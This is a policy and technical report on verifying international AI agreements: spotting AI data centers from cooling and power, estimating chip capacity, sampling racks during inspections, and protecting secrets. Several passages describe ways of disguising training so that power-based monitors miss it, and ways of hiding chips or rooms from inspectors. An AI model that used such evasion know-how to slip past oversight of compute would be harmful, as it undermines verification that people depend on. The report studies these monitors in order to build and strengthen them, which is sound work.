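Scher and Thiergart considered whether cooling could distinguish the two kinds of data center. Some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but some H100s use air cooling. They also expected that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. They were most concerned about small sites, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts and a developer could link several such clusters for one training run. They recommended monitoring both chips and data centers, but relying more on tracking chips from the factory onward.

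Koopmanschap and Barten's strongest sign of a data center is a cooling-tower array beside a very small building. This sign might also help identify AI facilities, because AI racks draw much more power than ordinary ones and so need more cooling for the same floor area. It is less reliable for a building with several floors, since four floors of ordinary servers would need about four times as much cooling as one floor. It can also miss AI facilities with a lot of space, such as Khazna's Ajman site, which the company calls AI-optimized despite its low announced power density.

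Differences in cooling between buildings on the same campus may be another sign. Lockwood says that Fairwater keeps its GPUs in one building and its storage and general-purpose processors in another, which is air-cooled. The second building, which is long and has a single story, is probably the hall where SynMax's drone found no strong thermal signal. If so, the external equipment distinguishes the AI hall from the ordinary one at Fairwater. The same reasoning would fail at an Amazon site, where a building full of AI chips may have no visible fans.

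Analysts also use information that is not in the images. Epoch AI mostly covers data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, to focus on those designed for AI, and it infers the likely chips from the owner and the date. This approach is reasonable for public research on American companies, but a verifier could not assume that a rival state's undeclared site followed the same pattern. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group focuses on cooling because it helps estimate power. Analysts have to use other evidence to identify the type of chip.

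Cryptocurrency mines are easy to mistake for AI data centers because they are also full of computers, use a lot of power around the clock and release it as heat. But bitcoin mines use chips built for a single calculation, which cannot train an AI model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500 megawatts. Many AI data centers have similar capacities, and there are enough mines to cause a lot of false alarms.

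Backup generators may help to distinguish AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. A mine loses income during a power cut, but it has no customers waiting for answers, so its owner has less reason to pay for generators. A large site with heavy cooling and no generators might therefore be a mine. However, some of the largest AI data centers, which would be the most serious to misclassify, now have little backup power too, so this test is least reliable for them.

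Verifiers should record separately whether a building is a data center and whether it is an AI facility. If the weather service's building had rows of chillers, generators, a substation and a cooling array that was warm at night, an analyst could classify it as an operating data center but would have to record its status as an AI facility as undetermined. That would still be enough to ask the owner about the chips inside or to request a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar use of satellite and infrared images to identify suspect sites for inspectors.

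## Estimating computing capacity from power draw

The cooling equipment that identifies a data center also indicates how much power its computers can use, because nearly all of that power becomes heat. An analyst can use the power to estimate the number of chips and then the computing capacity, which determines the site's category under the sample definition. Each step adds error, and the last one usually depends on inferring which chips are inside.

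### Four meanings of "power"

When a permit or news report gives a data center's power in megawatts, the number may refer to any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The most power the utility has agreed to supply | The owner and the utility; outsiders sometimes, from public filings or the size of the substation |
| Installed capacity | The most power the site's equipment can use | The owner; outsiders roughly, by counting equipment |
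| Peak draw | The most power the site has actually used | The owner; the utility, for power from the grid |
| Average draw | Energy used, divided by time | The owner; the utility, for power from the grid |

A site's IT capacity, total capacity and average power draw can differ considerably. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT capacity of 15.1 gigawatts and a total capacity, including cooling and other overhead, of 19.6 gigawatts. Their average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who mistook a 70-megawatt average draw for the capacity of a 100-megawatt site would underestimate that capacity by 30 percent.

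The grid connection is more likely to give an overestimate. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), operators typically contract for the highest demand the facility could theoretically reach, but computers draw well below their rated maximum. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that even demanding training runs drew on average no more than 76 percent of the rated power of an eight-chip H100 server.

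A state can probably get meter readings from its own utilities, but a rival state cannot get them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the rival could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. They expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

Even an accurate reading of grid power can misstate how much power a data center uses. The Abilene campus started on its own gas generators, so a meter on its grid connection would have missed that power. A shared substation can lead to an overestimate. If a 150-megawatt substation supplies a data center and a factory, its size sets an upper limit on the data center's grid supply but does not show how the two divide the power. The utility may also have sized the substation for buildings that don't exist yet.

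Backup generators give another estimate of a site's peak power, since owners often install enough to cover it, but an analyst who relied on them alone could be wrong by a factor of two or three. A site that peaks at 100 megawatts might have only 30 megawatts of generators, for storage, networks and a few essential servers, if its owner is willing to let training stop during a power cut. Or its permit might list 200 megawatts of generators because it includes a second building that the owner later canceled.

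### From cooling equipment to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI often starts its estimates with the cooling equipment. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The first three steps give the power:

Cooling capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

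Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting add somewhat to the heat that the cooling system has to remove. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would therefore have a total capacity of 120 or 140 megawatts. Ordinary PUE, the more common measure, is the same ratio calculated from energy use over a period. It is usually a little lower, because the peak figure has to allow for cooling on the hottest days.

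The next three steps convert IT power into computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maximum rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead accounts for the rest of the server, such as memory and general-purpose processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 to cover both overheads. The final divisor is the H100's speed in 8-bit format, so a count based on 16-bit speed could differ.

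For example, Newkirk and colleagues give a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so one megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s.

If Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips, it can work backward:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

*Defining and Verifying Categories of AI Compute Facilities* treats an estimate based on power draw as more reliable than one based on cooling, but the information it requires is harder to get. An owner's declaration would provide that information directly, and the verifier could then compare the estimate with the visible cooling equipment.

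### Checking the estimates

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute per cooling tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is less than one percent above the model's estimate.

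This agreement supports only the first step, from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI lists each building at the Omaha site at 79 megawatts of IT power, so if the building in the image is one of them, its towers have about 2.7 times the cooling capacity its computers need. Epoch AI's method puts cooling capacity between IT power and total facility power, and total facility power would be at most 95 megawatts for a 79-megawatt building with a peak PUE of 1.2. The reason for the gap is unclear, but Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may serve more than one building. An analyst who applied the formula to the towers alone would estimate the building's IT power at 175 to 210 megawatts.

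Based on product specifications, Epoch AI reports that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the cooling model's estimate, depending on the equipment's operating conditions. It has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI estimates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure 80 percent of the time.

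The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the model may do worse on a new site. Some of the reference values are also estimates. A fair test would compare the model's predictions with metered power at sites that Epoch AI had not used for tuning.

The factor of 1.4 is more useful to a verifier. It turns an estimate of 100 megawatts into a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside that range. Analysts also have to identify the cooling equipment correctly, which Epoch AI at first failed to do at Fairwater.

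Comparing several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. The estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts for each building at Stargate Abilene came from six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The highest was 37 percent above the lowest.

The agreement between these sources is reassuring because they can be wrong in different ways. A substation may be oversized and a company may announce more than it builds, but these errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. News reports that repeat one announcement should count as a single source. An undeclared site would probably have no announcements or public permits, so its estimate might rest on the cooling equipment alone.

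### Equal power, unequal computing

Even a perfect power measurement leaves the type of chip unknown. The table compares five sites in Epoch AI's data.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
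| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

New Carlisle has the most power of the sites Epoch AI covers, but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity. Abilene has about 2.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger.

This difference could lead two analysts who agree on a site's power to put it in different categories. Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents is below MIRI's threshold of 100,000 for the first round of declarations. At Omaha's ratio of 840 per megawatt, the same 170 megawatts would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the threshold.

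For most sites, Epoch AI has to infer which chips are installed. It estimates which chips each company owns over time and assumes they go into use about one quarter after sale. For a Google data center that began operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. These inferences are reasonable for companies that design their own chips, but less reliable when a building's owner rents space to others or has bought chips that do not appear in sales records.

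Epoch AI also adjusts the Horinger estimate for empty racks by multiplying each building's reported chip capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. Individual buildings may be fuller or emptier than this average, so the estimate for any one of them could be too low or too high.

Satellite images did help to date the site's growth. Moving fans can leave colored streaks in an image, and Epoch AI used these streaks as one sign that a building was operating. It counted one Horinger building as operational in March 2026, a second from May 12 and a third from August 18. The estimated computing capacity rose from 19,000 to 41,000 and then 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to begin operating around December 22, 2026, which would bring the site to 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger would then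 cross the 100,000 threshold if the estimates of its chips and occupancy are right.

Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts of IT power to each building at Omaha, but the buildings hold different chips. The first two, which opened in 2024, have about 40,000 and 48,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which Epoch AI estimates opened in June 2026, has about 111,000. Epoch AI expects two more to open in 2028, with about 304,000 and 401,000. The fifth building would have about ten times the computing capacity of the first, although the two might look nearly identical from above and use the same power.

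Newer buildings do not always compute more per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that a Horinger building opening in early 2028 will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 274 per megawatt, well below the site's present ratio. So a verifier could not correct for chip type by assuming steady yearly improvement.

It would be safer to report a range and assign a category only if the whole range is on one side of the threshold. Even if Epoch AI is right about the chips, applying the factor of 1.4 to Horinger's power gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is undetermined at a threshold of 100,000. Omaha's range, 142,000 to 279,000, is entirely above the threshold. But if the chips at Omaha were also unknown and might be as inefficient as Horinger's, its range would start at about 81,000 and Omaha would be undetermined too.

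The same problem affects the sample definition's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 20 megawatts of IT power would have about 9,500 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio, just below the limit, and about 24,700 at Abilene's.

### How much power 16 chips use

MIRI's lower threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which have a combined rated power of 20.4 kilowatts but draw less in use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) cites tests in which one such server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, so two would peak at about 16.8 kilowatts. Their average draw would be at most about 15.5 kilowatts, based on Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 76 percent of rated power. A rough figure of 20 kilowatts is enough for comparison with larger sites.

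Epoch AI warns that its methods may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, though the smallest sites it includes are under 50 megawatts. If satellite imagery starts to work well at 50 to 100 megawatts, the smallest covered site, with two servers, would have to draw 2,500 to 5,000 times as much power to reach that range. Even the 10-megawatt facilities that Clymer's classifier could recognize draw about 500 times as much power as the two servers.

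Two servers need no special substation or visible array of chillers. They use about as much power as 20 American homes, so they could run in an office or a university laboratory without changing the building's appearance. Newer chips make such small installations even harder to detect. Sixteen H100-equivalents take up about a tenth of an Nvidia GB200 rack and draw roughly 10 kilowatts.

A meter on the whole building would not help much either. In a 50-megawatt data center, 20 kilowatts is 0.04 percent of the load, far less than the normal variation in cooling. In a smaller building, the utility might notice the increase but could not tell the servers from new ovens or an electric vehicle charger. A party to the agreement therefore cannot check the 16-chip threshold from outside and would have to rely on chip registries, sales records, declarations, inspections and reports from insiders.

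### Telling training from serving users

Verifiers might also use power draw to determine what the chips are doing. This information would matter for rules that allow chips to be used for answering users' requests but not for training models, though it would not change a site's category if the category depends on capacity.

Training models and serving users can produce different patterns of power draw. In training, thousands of chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, usually about once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which made the power draw of a whole data center fluctuate by tens of megawatts. When chips serve users, the draw varies without a steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times, the system keeps regrouping them, and processing a prompt tends to use more power than generating the answer.

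The amount of power a facility draws is less useful for distinguishing training from inference than how that draw varies over time. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the rated power unused and inference about 21 percent. But a training cluster with some idle servers could leave as much unused as inference does.

The most detailed measurements so far come from single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that had not been used to develop it. They also altered training in four ways to make it look like inference. For three of these, the software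 detected at least 99 percent of the altered training, even when no examples of that alteration had been used to develop it. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a second test raised this to at least 98 percent. The alterations reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

Verifiers could also read the sensors built into the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator controls the software that reports these readings, so the method also needs secure hardware to prevent false reports. An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors must be able to install and protect it.

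Both studies trained their software on examples of prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an H200 only during permitted use (serving a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. Some tests mixed training and inference on the same chip, either alternating between them or running both at once. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

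That rate is low for one chip, but it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips with separate monitors. The verifier would have to combine the readings or monitor only a sample of the chips. The experiment also used a small model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the work to defeat it.

The initial recordings are another weakness. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But when the recordings included some training, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would have to control how they make the recordings. They could then test the monitor with a known training job, though this test did not expose every faulty recording.

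A single meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but the evidence that it can detect AI training comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's total power and searched for the rhythm of a large training run. Their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Monthly or hourly electricity records would not show the rhythm. A satellite's thermal image would not show it either, because it captures one moment and the heat it shows has already passed through slow-moving loops of water.

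In the simulated facility, the main job used 90 percent of the computing power while eight smaller training jobs ran in the background. The method still found every run when the main job's share fell to 20 percent. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training. Most had little effect, but the most successful hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. When the verifier combined recordings over a full day, the method caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

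These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data center. The training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and did not check it against measured power. Batteries installed to steady the load could also remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. Metered energy is even less useful for estimating the amount of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that it sets only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes power meters inside data centers among its six main approaches to verification, but warns that they have unsolved technical problems.

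A facility meter also detects regular power cycles from work other than training. Some large-batch inference jobs produce them, and a weather simulation may too, because its chips repeatedly compute and then exchange results. An alarm at the weather service's building would therefore not establish that someone was training a model there. The verifier would need to compare the signal with a recording of the declared simulation, which requires the owner's cooperation and inspectors on site.

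## Settling the category by declaration and on-site inspection

Inspectors at the weather service's building could open the racks and read the chip models to learn the site's capacity, instead of inferring it from fans or power. Inspection works much better if the owner has first given a detailed declaration, because inspectors can then compare it with what is in the building.

### What a declaration should contain

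The declaration "a data center with about 15,000 GPUs" is too vague to test, because almost any finding would fit it. The owner should have to make statements specific enough to be proven wrong.

| Item | What the owner declares | How inspectors can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A map of the site, with the substations and cooling plants that serve it | Follow the cables and pipes that cross the boundary |
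| Floor plans | Every room, its dimensions and the position of each rack | Measure rooms and compare them with the outside walls |
| Chips | Model, number and serial numbers in each rack, including spares | Count the racks and open some of them |
| Network | Which racks share links, the speed of each link, and lines that leave the site | Trace cables and read the rated speeds of ports |
| Power | Grid connection, generators, and IT power for each hall | Read meters and equipment labels |
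| Planned changes | Deliveries, removals and new halls, with dates | Compare the plans with the next visit's findings |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as ways to measure computing resources. Inspectors can work out the first two from the chip models, but they need the network plan to work out the connections. Spare chips belong in the declaration because the sample definition counts all chips present, running or not.

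*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, distinguishes declarations of ownership, in which owners would list their large clusters, from declarations of use, in which users would list the models, data and code they run on them. Declarations of use are far more sensitive, but a category based on capacity needs only declarations of ownership. A rival could use those to choose military targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

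Scher and Thiergart would have each country keep a registry of its AI chips and update it whenever an owner sells or moves them. They expect these registries to be hard to start, because millions of chips already exist and they know of no central record of them. New chips are easier to register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

### A visit in order

The following procedure is illustrative, though Scher and Thiergart propose several of its checks.

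1. Compare the building with its plans. If the rooms on the plans add up to 60 meters and the outside wall is 75 meters long, the owner has to explain the other 15. Inspectors should also follow power cables and coolant pipes to their ends, because a hidden hall would need both.

2. Count the racks, and choose some to open. Inspectors can count every rack by walking the aisles, but opening one takes longer. They should choose the sample on the spot, so that the owner cannot prepare those racks in advance.

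3. Check the chips' identities. Inspectors read the model and serial numbers and compare them with the declaration and the manufacturer's records. Someone could copy a label, so an electronic check would be better. The H100 contains a secret key that it can use to identify itself, but Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how well the chip protects this key.

4. Trace the network links. Inspectors check which halls share fast links and whether any line to another site exceeds the agreed data rate. They should also note unused ports, which a crew could connect later.

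5. Record what has changed. Inspectors compare serial numbers and rack positions with the last visit's record, and match each arrival or departure to a notice from the owner.

A rack that differs from the declaration may indicate a violation, or a technician may have replaced a broken server and forgotten to update the list. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if verifiers treated every technical fault as deliberate, but that deterrence weakens if owners can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction. It recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps for disclosure and investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

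### How many racks to open

Suppose a site has 1,000 racks and 5 percent of them, or 50, differ from the declaration. Inspectors open 60 at random. The probability that they find at least one of the 50 is one minus the probability that all 60 match:

1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941) ≈ 0.958

The simpler formula 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, which would be exact if inspectors could pick the same rack twice, gives 0.954. Either way, inspectors have about a 95 to 96 percent chance of finding a discrepancy.

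This result depends on four assumptions:

- Every rack is on the list from which inspectors choose. Racks in a hidden room have no chance of selection.
- The choice is random, and the owner cannot predict it.
- Nobody moves or changes a rack between the choice and the check.
- Inspectors recognize every discrepancy in a rack they open. If they recognized only 80 percent, the probability would fall to about 92 percent.

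If a sample contains no discrepancies, inspectors would probably have noticed if 50 or more racks were wrong, but they could much more easily have missed smaller discrepancies. The result does not mean that the declaration has a 95 percent chance of being true.

| Racks that differ, out of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 finds one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 98% | 47 |
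| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

The first and last rows correspond to the thresholds in the sample definition. An owner who declares 1,000 ordinary racks and no AI chips might be hiding 61 of the newest Nvidia racks among them, enough to make the site a large AI compute facility. A random sample of 60 racks would almost certainly include at least one of those. A single Nvidia rack would make the site a small facility, but the sample would usually miss it. Random sampling can therefore show that a site is not large, but it is poor at showing that a site is not covered at all.

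Inspectors can target racks that stand out as well as choosing at random. An Nvidia rack among ordinary ones would stand out because it has coolant pipes and draws about ten times as much power. Three air-cooled H100 servers also exceed the lower threshold but would be harder to spot.

### Checking a building before it is finished

Inspectors cannot sample racks in a room they do not know about, and such rooms are easiest to find during construction. In a practice called design information verification, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a nuclear plant with the design its owner has submitted. They visit during and after construction and look for hidden rooms and piping. An undeclared pipe could carry nuclear material away from the points where inspectors measure it, and the pipe may be impossible to see once it is behind concrete.

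Baker and colleagues propose similar checks to confirm that a data center has no hidden room for an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would look for coolant lines, power cables and fiber ducts that lead to places not on the plans. A good time to visit Khazna's Ajman site would have been May or June 2025, when workers were still covering the foundations. The method doesn't work for data centers that are already built, and in a converted factory like Colossus inspectors could check only the conversion.

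Cameras could monitor facilities between inspections. The IAEA's cameras are tamper-evident, so interference leaves traces, and Baker and colleagues suggest using the same type in AI data centers. Most data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to want to install their own and point them at the chips. The two also propose that both sides monitor the entrances used for equipment, as the parties to START did at certain missile plants.

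Inspectors can use suppliers' records to check an owner's declaration independently. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so if suppliers had delivered cooling plates for 260 racks to a site that declared 200, inspectors would ask about the other 60. Suppliers can make mistakes or forge documents, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate further, not proof that the declaration is false.

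Baker and colleagues would also send inspectors to suspected undeclared sites, but they warn that searching satellite images and public information could miss well-hidden data centers or many small clusters. AI servers can be housed in unlikely buildings even when nobody is hiding them. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an executive searching rural America for computing power to rent found some in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop.

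Baker and colleagues class all four measures as supplements, because each is limited in scope or an owner could get around it. Together, they can still make evasion harder. For example, an owner who leaves a room off the builders' plans also has to explain its equipment to suppliers and keep its racks away from the cameras.

### What a chip count leaves open

A correct chip inventory is enough to tell whether a facility belongs to a category defined by computing capacity, but it does not show how the chips are used. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

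A manager can also change how computing power is used with a single decision. Hindustan Times reports that Google cut the computing power of a team led by the AI researcher Noam Shazeer in favor of another project.

Inspectors can at least ask whether the declared use makes sense. Baker and colleagues note that it would be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The same claim from a weather service would be plausible but could still be false.

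MIRI's draft agreement calls for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters are used. Possible methods include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared computations elsewhere to see whether the results match. The international agency in charge would treat clusters differently based on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. The weather service's building might therefore get lighter checks than an AI company's cluster with the same chips, while a military cluster might need methods that reveal less. If no method gave the agency enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

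The draft leaves the details of this treatment open. But a cluster's likely use would affect only how the agency checks it, not whether the agreement covers it, so a false claim about use would not exempt the owner from inspection.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to restrict use through the network layout. The owner would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. Each group could still answer users' text requests, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the layout without seeing any code. However, it could prevent legitimate work that needs to transfer more data, such as generating video, and new training methods might work despite the slow links. It would probably not suit the weather service either, whose simulation needs fast links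 across many racks.

### Sorting compute by purpose

A verifier needs records of the work itself to classify computing by purpose. The most detailed recent proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which calls for AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by shifting computing power to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. Companies would show that they had done so by publishing audited accounts of how they use their chips.

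Each company would first log every job, recording the type of GPU, the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), the time and the user. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and datasets. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results were later used in training. It would also include the conversation unless the company had agreed not to keep it.

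AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which helps make models more capable, and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. In one of the proposal's examples, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the computing power and serving customers takes 19 percent. A third-party auditor would check the account.

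Dean and Larsen do not consider this basic version reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, though this figure is an estimate rather than a trial result. They are particularly worried about work done on outside computers and capabilities research labeled as something else, both of which they say can happen without explicit deception. They also concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work.

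An error of 6 percent could matter a great deal near a limit. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, considers a cap of 15 percent. If the error is six percentage points of all computing, a company that reports 12 percent could be using 18 percent, and a careful verifier would have to record the result as undetermined.

Supporters argue that this kind of access is hard to avoid. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with medium confidence that nearly any limit on AI research resources, short of switching off the chips, requires such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

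A purpose criterion therefore requires much more access than a capacity criterion. An inspector can count chips by reading labels, but an auditor checking how a company has sorted its work may have to examine unpublished code, training data, customers' accounts and private conversations. Even with that access, the auditor could not classify a building, because the proposed log has no field for location. A treaty that classified facilities by purpose would have to add one, and at a shared data center it would need logs from every tenant.

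The American rule on rented chips requires less information because it depends only on who the customers are. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters need a license to supply a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data center that does not answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation. This gives operators a reason to answer, but officials still have to verify the answers.

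### Protecting military and commercial secrets

Governments and companies may refuse inspections because inspectors could learn military plans, copy a valuable model or leave a listening device behind. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may have to show so much to prove its compliance that it believes it is less secure.

Commercial secrecy can limit even friendly reviews. In 2026 Anthropic invited the nonprofit METR to examine sensitive internal data and interview its researchers about the speed of AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying Anthropic "redacted a lot" of the resulting report, partly because the information was commercially sensitive. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. A company would presumably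 be more reluctant to give inspectors from a rival state the same access.

One reply is managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see but must still let them answer the agreed question. Other treaties already use it. When one state requests a challenge inspection of another's site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems. Baker and colleagues note that, for decades, host representatives have accompanied nuclear arms control inspectors at all times. In a data center, the host could turn off the screens and have its own technicians open the racks that inspectors choose. This should be enough for counting chips, because inspectors can read a chip's model number without learning what work the chip is doing.

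If inspectors have to check how a facility is used, the parties could limit what the inspectors' instruments reveal. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 proposal on MIRI's website, describes a system that would record data from the network between the owner's AI servers and analyze it in a closed environment. The verifier would receive only a statement in a format agreed beforehand. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because the system would repeat and cross-check its calculations under physical monitoring.

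The two sides could also use equipment that they both trust. Baker and colleagues suggest simple monitoring devices with a published design. The host could check for hidden functions by scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample, and could also keep the devices off the internet. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, which would apply the same idea to a whole building. Like the closed environment, these are still proposals.

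Confidential computing uses features of a chip to let approved software process data without exposing the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that some recent Nvidia chips offer it and that it can support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot project to test AI models. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

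Until such tools are ready, an agreement could rely on managed access to verify a facility's capacity, but would have much weaker assurance about how the facility is used. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, but to monitor the safety of their models, not to classify their computing facilities.

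### How soon a facility could change category

An inspector's finding describes the site on the day of the visit. If the category depends on use, the finding could be out of date by that evening. A training run on ten thousand H100s working at half their maximum 8-bit speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assumed for smaller clusters, would reach the MIRI draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A monthly visit could miss the whole run, and a report every two weeks would come too late to stop it.

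Changes in capacity usually take longer, but how much longer depends on what the site already has. An uncovered site with empty rack positions and enough spare power and cooling could become a large AI compute facility by installing 61 of the newest Nvidia racks. A site without the spare power and cooling would first need new equipment, much of which satellites could see. Inspectors should therefore record a site's spare capacity as well as its chips, and visit sites with a lot of spare capacity more often.

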